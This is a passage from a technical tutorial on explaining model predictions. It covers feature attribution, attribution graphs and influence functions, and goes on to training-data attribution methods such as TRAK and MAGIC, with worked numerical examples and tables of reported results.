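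Passing credit back to earlier sources matters more in long conversations. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 removals. There were more weights to estimate than measurements, and the penalty left only a few weights above zero. For one model, repeating the attribution for each source found, back through earlier turns, raised the share of true sources recovered from 41.6 to 85.7 per cent.

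### From words to internal features

Words and sentences are often the wrong units for explaining what a model computes, because the effect of a word depends on those around it. The later layers of a network take the hidden values of an earlier layer as their input, so we can treat those values as the features instead. A single hidden value rarely has a clear meaning, however, since it may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's hidden values h as a sum of patterns:

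h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern and each a is its strength, which is zero for most patterns on any given text. Researchers usually name such an internal feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. These texts show when the feature is active, but not how it affects the output.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compares attribution scores with that effect. Its sparse autoencoder splits one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, into 32,768 features. The researchers trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to judge from these features whether a film review was positive. They computed each feature's average score over 2,000 sentences. Then they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next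 word. The table gives the rank correlations between scores and effects. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

| Classifier and score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear: plain weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Small network: SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Small network: Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |

SHAP agreed modestly with the size of the effects but did not reliably agree with their direction. The linear classifier's weights showed the opposite pattern. Part of the explanation is that the SHAP scores were averaged over 2,000 sentences. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies a feature's weight by the difference between the feature's value and its background average. The tested sentences and the background came from the same collection, so these differences nearly cancel when averaged. If a feature with a weight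 of 2 averages 0.50 in the background and 0.49 in the tested sentences, its average score is −0.02, even though raising the feature always makes the classifier's answer more positive. Scores for single sentences avoid this cancellation, which fits the earlier finding that they contain some information about direction.

The scores also explain the classifiers, whereas the test changes GPT-2. A weak correlation shows that SHAP scores from such a classifier are a poor guide to what the language model does with its features. It does not prove that SHAP misdescribes the classifier, because a feature can help a classifier identify a review's sentiment without having much influence on GPT-2's next word. Comparing the methods with each other would not have revealed the problem, since SHAP and the two gradient methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other on the small network.

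In another test with known answers, the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment to neutral sentences, or deleted the only emotional word from others. A feature changed by the addition scored higher than a randomly chosen one 79 per cent of the time. For deletions the figure was 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The paper suggests that a deletion makes small changes to many features.

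### Attribution graphs

Instead of training a separate classifier, we can trace the effect of internal features through the language model itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, do this in *Circuit Tracing* with what they call attribution graphs. (Walker and Ewetz use the same name for their graphs, which link tokens instead of internal features.) The method makes the model linear for one prompt:

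1. Train a replacement for the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what those parts output instead of reproducing their input.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors by which it rescales its hidden values. Hold both fixed.
3. Add whatever the replacement got wrong as separate error terms, so that the output on this prompt is exactly the original's.

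The total input to each active feature is now a weighted sum of earlier features, token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) and error terms, plus a constant. Each link in the graph is a fixed weight times a feature's strength, as in the bank's linear model. The researchers then remove the weakest links to make the graph readable.

Freezing the attention causes a problem similar to freezing a router. Suppose a token draws on two earlier tokens with values of 4 and 1 and attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The result is 3.25, and the graph attributes 3 of it to the first token because it holds the attention weights fixed. If we remove that token, all the attention goes to the second one and the result falls to 1, a drop of only 2.25. The graph also cannot show why the model attended to the first token, which is sometimes the main thing to explain.

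The error terms are a second gap, since they affect the output but have no interpretation. A graph also leaves out inactive features, so it may not show that one feature mattered by keeping another switched off. Because the replacement model is a surrogate, it can match the original model's output on a prompt while computing it differently.

The researchers therefore test a graph by changing features in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin, and the graph shows Texas as an intermediate step. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changes the answer to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model uses the Texas step on that prompt, but a different prompt needs a new graph and new tests.

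## From nearest neighbours to influence functions

Scores for pixels, sentences or internal features take the trained network as given. We can also explain a prediction by tracing it back to training examples, as we did with the nearest-neighbour classifier. Three past borrowers, A, B and C, voted on our applicant's loan. Deleting either A or B would have made the bank refuse it. Deleting C would have changed nothing, because D, who would have replaced C, also defaulted. So an example can resemble the input without affecting the output. In this classifier, an example can't affect the output without resembling the input, because only the neighbours vote.

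In a deep network, a training example can influence the prediction for an input it does not resemble, because training on it changes parameters that the network uses for every input. Measuring influence therefore requires a different method from measuring similarity.

### Neighbours inside a network

Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between photographs, since shifting a picture slightly can change most of its pixels. The network's hidden values often work better. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, use them to turn a trained network into a new classifier:

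1. Run every training image through the network and store the output of each layer.
2. For a new image, find the 75 training images with the most similar outputs in each layer.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours in all layers that have a different label.
4. Compare this count with the counts for a set of held-out images and their true labels. A label's score is the share of held-out images with at least as many disagreeing neighbours. The label with the highest score is the prediction, and its score is the prediction's credibility.

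With four layers there are 300 neighbours. If 30 of them disagree with a label, and 150 of 750 held-out images have at least 30 disagreeing neighbours, the label's score is 150/750 = 0.2.

The new classifier was about as accurate as the original network. It scored 99.1 per cent against the network's 99.2 on handwritten digits, 90.9 against 90.6 on house numbers, and 93.6 against 93.4 on traffic signs. On distorted images and images from unknown classes, its credibility dropped below 10 per cent, while the original network's confidence was 20 to 50 per cent.

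Papernot and McDaniel offer the neighbours as explanations. This is reasonable for their classifier, which predicts by counting neighbours, but not for the original network, even though the two models are about equally accurate.

Even for the new classifier, the neighbours are only part of the explanation, because the distance that selects them comes from training on all the data. In the bank's one-unit network, a person with an income of 5 and a debt of 2 has a hidden value of 1, and so does a person with an income of 10 and a debt of 7, so the two are identical inside the network. After the single training step described earlier, which used a third person, their hidden values are 1.46 and 1.96. A training example can therefore change which people count as neighbours even when it is not one of them.

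### Training as a sum of comparisons

That training step, on a borrower with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, raised the score of the person with an income of 5 and a debt of 2 from 6 to 8.31. We can predict this rise by comparing how each person's score changes with the parameters.

| Parameter | Gradient of the borrower's score | Gradient of the other person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on income | 20 | 25 |
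| Weight on debt | 5 | 10 |
| Bias of the hidden unit | 5 | 5 |
| Weight on the hidden unit | 1 | 1 |
| Bias of the score | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the entries in each row and adding the results gives 500 + 50 + 25 + 1 + 1 = 577. This number, the dot product, is large when the same parameter changes move both scores the same way. The borrower's score was 2 too low, so its squared loss fell by 4 per unit of increase in the score, a number we call the example's pull. Multiplying the learning rate by the pull and the dot product gives 0.001 × 4 × 577 = 2.31, which matches the actual rise. For the average applicant, whose hidden unit is off, the dot product is only 1, so the score rises by 0.004.

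Every training step changes the output in this way, so the final output is the initial output plus a long sum of comparisons with training examples. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proves this for steps that shrink towards zero and writes the result as

output(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

Here b is the output before training and K(x, xᵢ) is the dot product for x and example i, summed over training. The formula looks like a kernel machine, a model that stores training examples and predicts with a weighted sum of their similarities to the input. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples" and that this makes networks much easier to interpret.

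But an ordinary kernel machine has one fixed weight per example. In this formula, aᵢ is the example's average pull, and the average counts each moment of training in proportion to how similar x and xᵢ were at that moment. The weight therefore depends on x, as Domingos notes. Suppose a training example has a pull of 4 early in training and −1 later, after its output has overshot, and we compare it with two inputs:

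| | Early similarity | Late similarity | Total similarity K | Contribution | Weight a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input P | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 2.75 |
| Input Q | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 | −0.375 |

The example is equally similar to both inputs, yet it raised one output and lowered the other. We can't tell from similarity alone which output it raised, so its influence is harder to follow than a nearest-neighbour vote.

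Later work tried to fix the weights. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) does so by assuming that no example's pull changes sign during training, which rules out the overshoot in the table. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) says it is debatable whether Domingos's formula describes kernel machines or something more general. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) treats the formula as a collection of kernel machines, one for each training step. It also finds that the steps used in practice are too large for the formula to be accurate, and derives an exact version for steps of ordinary size. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, the pull on the logarithm of the correct label's probability never changes. The collection then reduces to one kernel machine with fixed weights,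 provided the untrained network gives the same output for every input.

Even with fixed weights, the similarity measure depends on the path the parameters took, and every training example helped determine that path. The sum also describes only the training run that took place. Suppose a model predicts a single number, starts at 0, and trains on two records that both equal 10. Each record accounts for 5 of the final 10. If we delete one and retrain, the other moves the prediction to 10 by itself, so the deletion has no effect on the final prediction.

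### The effect of leaving one example out

We can measure how a training example affected a model by training the model again without it. The resulting change in the model's behaviour, such as its loss on a test image, is called the leave-one-out effect. Measuring this effect for each of 55,000 training images takes 55,000 further training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) therefore adapts a formula from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining.

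Let θ be the trained parameters, R(θ) the average loss over n training examples, and L(z, θ) the loss on the example z that we want to remove. The derivation changes the weight of z gradually:

1. Add a small extra weight ε to z, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε × L(z, θ). In R, each example has a weight of 1/n, so ε = −1/n removes z.
2. At the new minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero: ∇R(new θ) + ε∇L(z, new θ) = 0.
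3. Let Δ be the change in the parameters. The old gradient ∇R(θ) was zero because training had reached a minimum. After a small move it is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. It describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move.
4. For a small ε, the gradient of z's loss is nearly the same at the new parameters as at the old ones. The equation becomes HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
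5. With ε = −1/n, removing z moves the parameters by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
6. To see what this does to some output or loss f, take the dot product of this change with f's own gradient:

effect of removing z on f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

This is the influence function. Like the comparisons in the previous section, it multiplies two gradients, but it also includes H⁻¹, which accounts for how the rest of the data affects the change in parameters.

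A model that predicts one number for everybody, trained with squared loss on the records 1, 2 and 9, predicts their mean, 4. At 4, the loss on the record 9 has a gradient of 2 × (4 − 9) = −10, and the average loss has a second derivative of 2. The formula therefore gives a change of (1/3) × (−10/2) = −1.67 when the record 9 is removed, which lowers the prediction to 2.33. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

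The estimate falls short because the formula uses the curvature of the loss computed with the 9 still included. For a mean, the formula always gives (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is two thirds with three records. With 100 copies of each record, the fraction rises to 299/300. Removing one 9 then changes the mean by −0.01672, and the formula gives −0.01667.

In Koh and Liang's experiments with logistic regression on handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the effects of retraining.

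### Influence without resemblance

Logistic regression also shows how influence differs from similarity. For a training image x and a test image x_test, the influence formula multiplies their similarity, measured as x_test · H⁻¹x, by the model's error on each image. A training image that the model fits badly therefore has more influence than an equally similar one that it fits well.

H⁻¹ can even reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose images have two pixels that are usually bright together, and that H has 1s on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. For a test image (1, 0) and a training image (0.5, 1), the plain dot product is 0.5, but inserting H⁻¹ changes it to (0.5 − 0.8)/0.36 = −0.83. H⁻¹ gives much more weight to the difference between the pixels than to their overall brightness, because most of the data already determine how the model treats brightness. The difference has opposite signs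 in the two images, so the result is negative. Koh and Liang found the same effect in a model that distinguishes 1s from 7s, where many of the training images that made the model worse on a particular 7 were themselves 7s.

They then compared two classifiers trained on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. One was a kernel machine based on pixel distance, and the other used Inception, a deep network. For a test picture of a fish, the kernel machine's most influential training pictures were close in pixels, and nearby fish mostly helped the prediction while dogs mostly hurt it. With Inception, both dogs and fish could help or hurt, and one of the most helpful pictures was a dog that looked nothing like the fish. But the researchers had trained only the network's last layer, which makes it a linear model with fixed features, so the scores leave out the photographs that had trained the layers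 below.

Influence functions can also reveal a problem that is hard to see in a model's weights. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children who had not returned. Three of the four children left in the data had returned, so the model made wrong predictions for many other children. The weight on being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But for one of the wrong predictions, those four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient in the data.

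### How networks break the assumptions

The derivation relies on three assumptions, and deep networks usually violate all of them.

- *There is a single best set of parameters.* In the bank's one-unit network, doubling the hidden unit's weights and bias and halving the weight on its output leaves every score the same. The loss is flat in that direction, so its curvature is zero and H has no inverse. In practice researchers add a small number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. This can change the estimates a lot. A gradient of 0.01 divided by a curvature of 0.001 is 10, but with a damping of 0.01 it is 0.91.
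- *Training has reached the minimum.* Engineers often stop earlier to save computation or avoid overfitting. Step 3 then drops a gradient that is not zero, and retraining mixes the effect of the missing example with the effect of more training.
- *The change is small.* Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the training objective, but in a network the loss may curve so sharply that even a small move takes the parameters outside the region where steps 3 and 4 are accurate.

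Methods that follow the whole training run avoid the first two assumptions, but *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these methods have their own errors.

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a network that had not finished training. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the effects of retraining. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and the test used the 100 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested many more networks. The first classified iris flowers and was small enough for them to compute H exactly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the effects of retraining was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that adds curvature in every direction, and 0.51 without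 it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

The image experiments used the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it. The table gives the rank correlations for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
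|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates tend to get worse from the small networks at the top to the deep ones at the bottom. Weight decay helps on the digits but not consistently on the photographs. Each entry is based on a single test image, and for the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the image. The correlation also fell considerably for training images with lower estimated influence.

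On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training for two passes over the data without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and questioned the procedures used to validate the estimates. So we cannot tell from a low correlation alone whether the formula or the comparison is at fault.

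### A different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement between the formula and retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while the formula describes a small move from the trained ones.
2. Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, which retraining does not.
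3. Retraining continues to reduce the loss on all the other examples if the original training stopped early.
4. The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. Software only approximates H⁻¹.

The last two are calculation errors. The other three are differences in what is being estimated, and they accounted for most of the disagreement in networks for tabular data, images and text. All five were small for logistic regression.

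The mean of 1, 2 and 9 shows how much the third part can matter. Suppose training stops early, when the prediction is only 1. If we remove the 9 and continue training to the end, the prediction rises to 1.5. The rise comes entirely from the further training, but it makes the 9 look as if it had been holding the prediction down.

Bae and colleagues therefore define another target for the formula, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Starting from the trained parameters θˢ, it finds the θ that minimises

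average of D(new prediction, old prediction) − (1/n) × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

D measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved. With squared loss, it is the squared difference between the new prediction and the old one. The middle term raises the loss on z, and the last term keeps the parameters close to their original values. So the PBRF shows how the network would change if we made it worse on one example while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

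For the half-trained mean with no damping, minimising (θ − 1)² − (1/3)(θ − 9)² gives −3, while the influence formula gives −1.67. Both correctly show that the 9 had been pulling the prediction up, but the straight-line estimate is again well short because there are only three records.

To test this on networks trained on handwritten digits, the researchers removed 20 random training images one at a time and compared the formula's estimates of the change in test loss with three alternatives. These are the rank correlations:

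| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The formula predicts the PBRF much better than it predicts either kind of retraining. The retraining figures may somewhat understate the formula's accuracy, because most randomly chosen images have almost no effect. With 20 removals, a correlation of 0.3 can also easily arise by chance. Basu and colleagues got higher figures with images that the formula ranked as most influential.

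Other researchers have adopted this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the PBRF to justify applying the formula to language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the usual damped formula gives the exact influence for the PBRF. Here, "exact" applies to an infinitesimal change in an example's weight. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the training data, the error of the linear approximation grew sharply.

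Whether the PBRF is a good substitute for retraining depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for mislabelled examples needs only a ranking of what to check. Koh and Liang tested such a ranking on a logistic regression spam filter after flipping a tenth of the labels. Checking emails in order of their estimated influence on their own loss found the wrong labels faster than checking the emails with the highest loss. But a novelist who asks whether a model could have produced a passage without seeing their book is asking about retraining from scratch. The PBRF does not measure this, since it starts from a network that has already learned from the book.

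### Approximating the curvature

The bank's network with 10,501 parameters has a Hessian with 110 million entries. For a network with a billion parameters, the number is 10¹⁸, so nobody can store the matrix, let alone invert it.

One solution is to build up the answer step by step. For a single number a between 0 and 1,

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

and the same series works for matrices after suitable scaling. It needs only products of H with a list of numbers, which software can compute without writing H down. Koh and Liang used a version that samples training examples at random. But the series is slow where the loss is nearly flat. For a curvature of 0.5, ten terms give 1.998 instead of 2. For a curvature of 0.01, a hundred terms give only 63 instead of 100, so stopping early shrinks the flattest directions as if someone had added damping.

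K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces H with a simpler matrix. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, separate the simplifications:

1. Keep the curvature that comes from the loss as a function of the outputs, and drop the curvature of the network itself. The result is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature when the loss is a standard one.
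2. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own smaller matrix.
3. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the value coming in through that weight times an error signal coming back from the unit. The curvature depends on averages of products of these values and signals. K-FAC averages the values and the signals separately and multiplies the results.

The last simplification saves the most. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 units has 10,100 parameters and a matrix of 102 million entries, but K-FAC stores only two small tables with 20,201 entries in total. However, it ignores any connection between the incoming values and the error signals. Suppose a weight's incoming value is 2 and its error signal is 1 for half the examples, and both are 0 for the rest. The average of value² × signal² is 2. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of value², which is 2, by the average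 of signal², which is 0.5, and gets 1, half the true curvature. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one.

Hong and colleagues tested whether these losses matter. They trained small networks on 1,617 tiny images of digits, and for each setting retrained about 5,000 times on random halves of the data. They measured how well influence scores ranked the resulting changes. More accurate curvature gave better rankings, with K-FAC the worst, the full Hessian the best, and EK-FAC in between, although the differences narrowed as training converged. For a network with eight hidden layers, the table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total curvature error and to the total loss of ranking quality.

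| Simplification | 10 passes: curvature error | 10 passes: ranking loss | 1,000 passes: curvature error | 1,000 passes: ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of the Hessian | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| No interactions between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The simplification that distorts the curvature most is not always the one that harms the rankings most. Early in training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix adds little error to the curvature but causes most of the harm to the rankings. According to the paper's abstract, K-FAC's mismeasured curvature accounts for most of both the curvature error and the harm to the rankings, but in the paper's results this last step never causes more than 46 per cent of the harm to the rankings.

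*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in a method called ASTRA. It runs the series but rescales each direction by EK-FAC's estimate of its curvature, which narrows the gap in convergence speed between flat and steep directions. If the series starts from zero, its first step can reproduce EK-FAC's answer, and a few hundred more steps correct it. The correlation with retraining was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores over several trained networks often raised it to 0.6. On a convolutional network, the averaged scores reached a correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. The researchers also separated directions by curvature and found that the flattest ones, which a shortened series gets wrong, were essential for good estimates.

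These correlations are much higher than those of Bae and colleagues, but the tests differ. Here, as in the work of Hong and colleagues, each comparison removes many examples at once. This has a larger effect than removing one, and the effect is easier to distinguish from the randomness of training. The benefit of better curvature may also depend on the task. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, traced the outputs of language models to their training data and found no clear improvement from EK-FAC's correction over plain K-FAC.

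## Measuring influence over whole training runs and groups of examples

An influence function uses one trained network to estimate the effect of leaving out one training example. That effect is usually tiny when there are thousands of examples, and the final parameters don't show how training reached them. Other methods therefore remove many examples at a time, or track an example's effect through the training run.

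### Retraining on random subsets

A datamodel does for training data what LIME does for input features, but leaving out random training examples means training a new network each time. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, build one in four steps:

1. Choose an output to explain. For a test photograph, they use the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label.
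2. Train a new network on a random half of the training examples and record the margin.
3. Repeat this many times with different halves.
4. Fit margin ≈ b + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 if not. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero.

The weight wᵢ estimates how much example i changes the margin, averaged over random subsets and the randomness of training, so it describes a training procedure rather than any particular network.

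For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 small training photographs. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors would need about a week to train them all. The same networks can be used for every test photograph, because only the fit in step 4 changes. Training a large language model this many times would take too much computation.

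The linear fit works surprisingly well. Its predictions for new random subsets had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on them. It also predicted the effect of removing chosen groups. For half of the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 selected training photographs, or 0.4 per cent of the data, caused the network to misclassify the test photograph. Mislabelling 35 selected training photographs, instead of removing them, had the same effect.

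The weights depend on the size of the subsets. Suppose either of two near-identical photographs raises a margin by 4, and having both adds nothing more. Each photograph matters only when the other is missing. If the subsets are random halves of the data, the other is missing half the time, so each photograph gets a weight of 2. The weight falls to 1 with subsets of three quarters of the data, because the other is then missing only a quarter of the time. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on several subset sizes because the most useful size varied.

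### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers can check the predictions of a datamodel, or of almost any other attribution method, by retraining. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turned this check into the linear datamodeling score, which is now the usual measure. Most methods treat a group's importance as the sum of its members' scores, so the test adds up the scores of the examples in a subset and compares the total with the output of a network trained on that subset.

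Suppose a method gives the training examples A, B, C and D scores of 4, 1, 0 and −2 for one output, and we retrain on four subsets:

| Examples kept | Predicted (sum of scores) | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 7.0 |
| A and C | 4 | 7.5 |
| B and C | 1 | 3.0 |
| C and D | −2 | 2.5 |

The method ranks the subsets correctly except that it swaps the first two, so the rank correlation is 0.8. The linear datamodeling score is this correlation averaged over many test examples. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 retrained networks are usually enough to estimate it.

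Because only the order of the predictions counts, a method whose predictions are all ten times too large gets the same score as one that predicts the exact values. The score also depends on how much data each subset leaves out, so scores are comparable only if the subsets are of similar size.

### A cheaper approximation

TRAK aims at the same target as datamodels with only a handful of trained networks:

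1. Near the trained parameters, approximate the network's output by a linear function of the parameters. Each example's gradient then plays the role of its features.
2. Shrink these gradients, which have one entry per parameter, by multiplying them by a random matrix. This roughly preserves their dot products.
3. The problem now looks like logistic regression, for which statisticians have an accurate formula for the effect of removing an example. Apply it.
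4. Repeat this for several networks and average the scores.

Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match datamodels on CIFAR-10 and a language task while being 100 to 1,000 times faster to compute. But the approximation in step 1 describes the network only near its final parameters, so TRAK leaves out much of what happened during training.

### Sharing credit among training examples

Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, uses the Shapley formula with training examples as the players. The value of a set of examples is the performance of a model trained on it.

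In the earlier example of two records that both equal 10, whichever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing. Each gets a Shapley value of 5, although leaving out either one has no effect. Data Shapley measures each example's fair share of the credit, which is useful for deciding how much to pay the people who supplied the data. Calculating the values exactly takes 2ⁿ training runs for n examples, and Park and colleagues note that even estimates by sampling take thousands.

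In-Run Data Shapley avoids retraining by dividing the credit within a single run, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *dattri-LLM*. At each training step, it divides the resulting fall in the loss on a test example among the examples in the batch. If the step is small, the examples' contributions add up, so each one's Shapley value is its own contribution. The scores measure influence only within the run that took place, not how a model trained on other data would have behaved.

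### Following one training run

TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up the same kind of contribution without using the Shapley formula. For a training example z, it computes

sum over t of ηₜ × ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(z_test, θₜ)

where θₜ are the parameters saved at certain points in training and ηₜ is the learning rate. Each term estimates how much a step on z lowered the test loss at that moment. This is close to the sum of comparisons that Domingos used to describe training, and it has the same weakness, because later steps can undo what an earlier one did.

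Suppose a model predicts one number for everybody, starts at 0, and moves halfway towards each training record in turn. The first record is 8 and the second is 10, so the prediction goes to 4 and then to 7. The first step moved the prediction by 4. But without the first record, the second would have moved the prediction from 0 to 5, so the first added only 2 to the final result. Each later step halves the first record's effect, so ten more steps would shrink it to about 0.002.

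Unrolled differentiation includes this effect of later steps. It estimates the change in the final test loss from skipping z at step t as

ηₜ × ∇L(z_test, θ_T) · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θₜ)

where θ_T are the final parameters, I leaves a list of numbers unchanged, and each H is the Hessian for the batch at that step. Each factor in brackets shows how one later step shrinks or stretches the difference. In the example, the learning rate is 0.25 and the curvature is 2, so the factor is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

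A real run has thousands of such factors, each an enormous matrix. SOURCE, a method from 2024, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, so it needs only one curvature estimate per segment. This makes the calculation feasible, but the estimate is less accurate if the curvature changes quickly.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid approximating the curvature:

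1. Multiply each training example's loss by a weight, which is 1 in the original run. A weight of 0 would remove the example.
2. Fix the initial parameters and the order of the examples, so that repeating the run gives the same network.
3. Work back from the last training step to the first, and compute how a small change in each weight at each step would have changed the output. Software saves a few intermediate states and recomputes the rest.
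4. Add up these effects over all steps. The result is the exact derivative of the output with respect to every example's weight.

MAGIC predicts the output of a model trained without some examples by subtracting their derivatives from the original output. In the last example, if the first record has weight w, the final prediction is 5 + 2w. The original output, with w = 1, is 7, and the derivative is 2. Subtracting gives 5, which is the correct result for w = 0.

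MAGIC's estimates are often inexact even though the derivative behind them is exact. Suppose a model is trained only on the record 8, which it processes twice. Its prediction starts at 0, moves to 4 and then to 6. If the record has weight w, the final prediction is 8w − 2w². The derivative at w = 1 is 4, so MAGIC estimates that the model would predict 6 − 4 = 2 without the record, when it would actually stay at 0.

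The error is small when few examples are removed from a large dataset. With a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and the influence-function method EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses, whereas the other two methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's scores fell as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20 per cent.

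MAGIC needs a separate pass through training for every output it explains, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the network. Explaining a thousand outputs would take as much compute as several thousand training runs. TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single CIFAR-10 output, but they need little extra compute for each further output.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could fix this by running a few hundred ordinary training steps first and attributing only the steps that follow. The scores then leave out whatever the network learned in those first steps.

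### When two runs on the same data differ

The comparison between MAGIC and the other methods is not quite even because they predict different things. Training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on the same data give different networks. MAGIC predicts what one particular run would have produced with other data, while Datamodels and TRAK predict the average over runs and can't account for how a particular run differs from it.

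Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of any prediction for a fresh run in two:

average of (predicted − actual)² = (predicted − average actual)² + variance of actual

A better method can reduce the first term. The second comes from the randomness of training, and no attribution to data can remove it.

The effect of removing a single example can easily be smaller than this noise. Suppose a test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and removing one example raises it by 0.01 on average. To make the effect twice its standard error, we would have to train 3,200 networks with the example and another 3,200 without it. Removing hundreds of examples at once has a larger effect, which is one reason the linear datamodeling score uses groups.

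Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the randomness belongs in the definition of influence. In their account, a dataset determines a whole distribution of possible outputs, and an example's influence is the difference its removal makes to that distribution. They give three ways to measure it:

- Mean influence is the change in the average output.
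- Variance influence is the change in how much the output varies between runs.
- Wasserstein influence measures how far the outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

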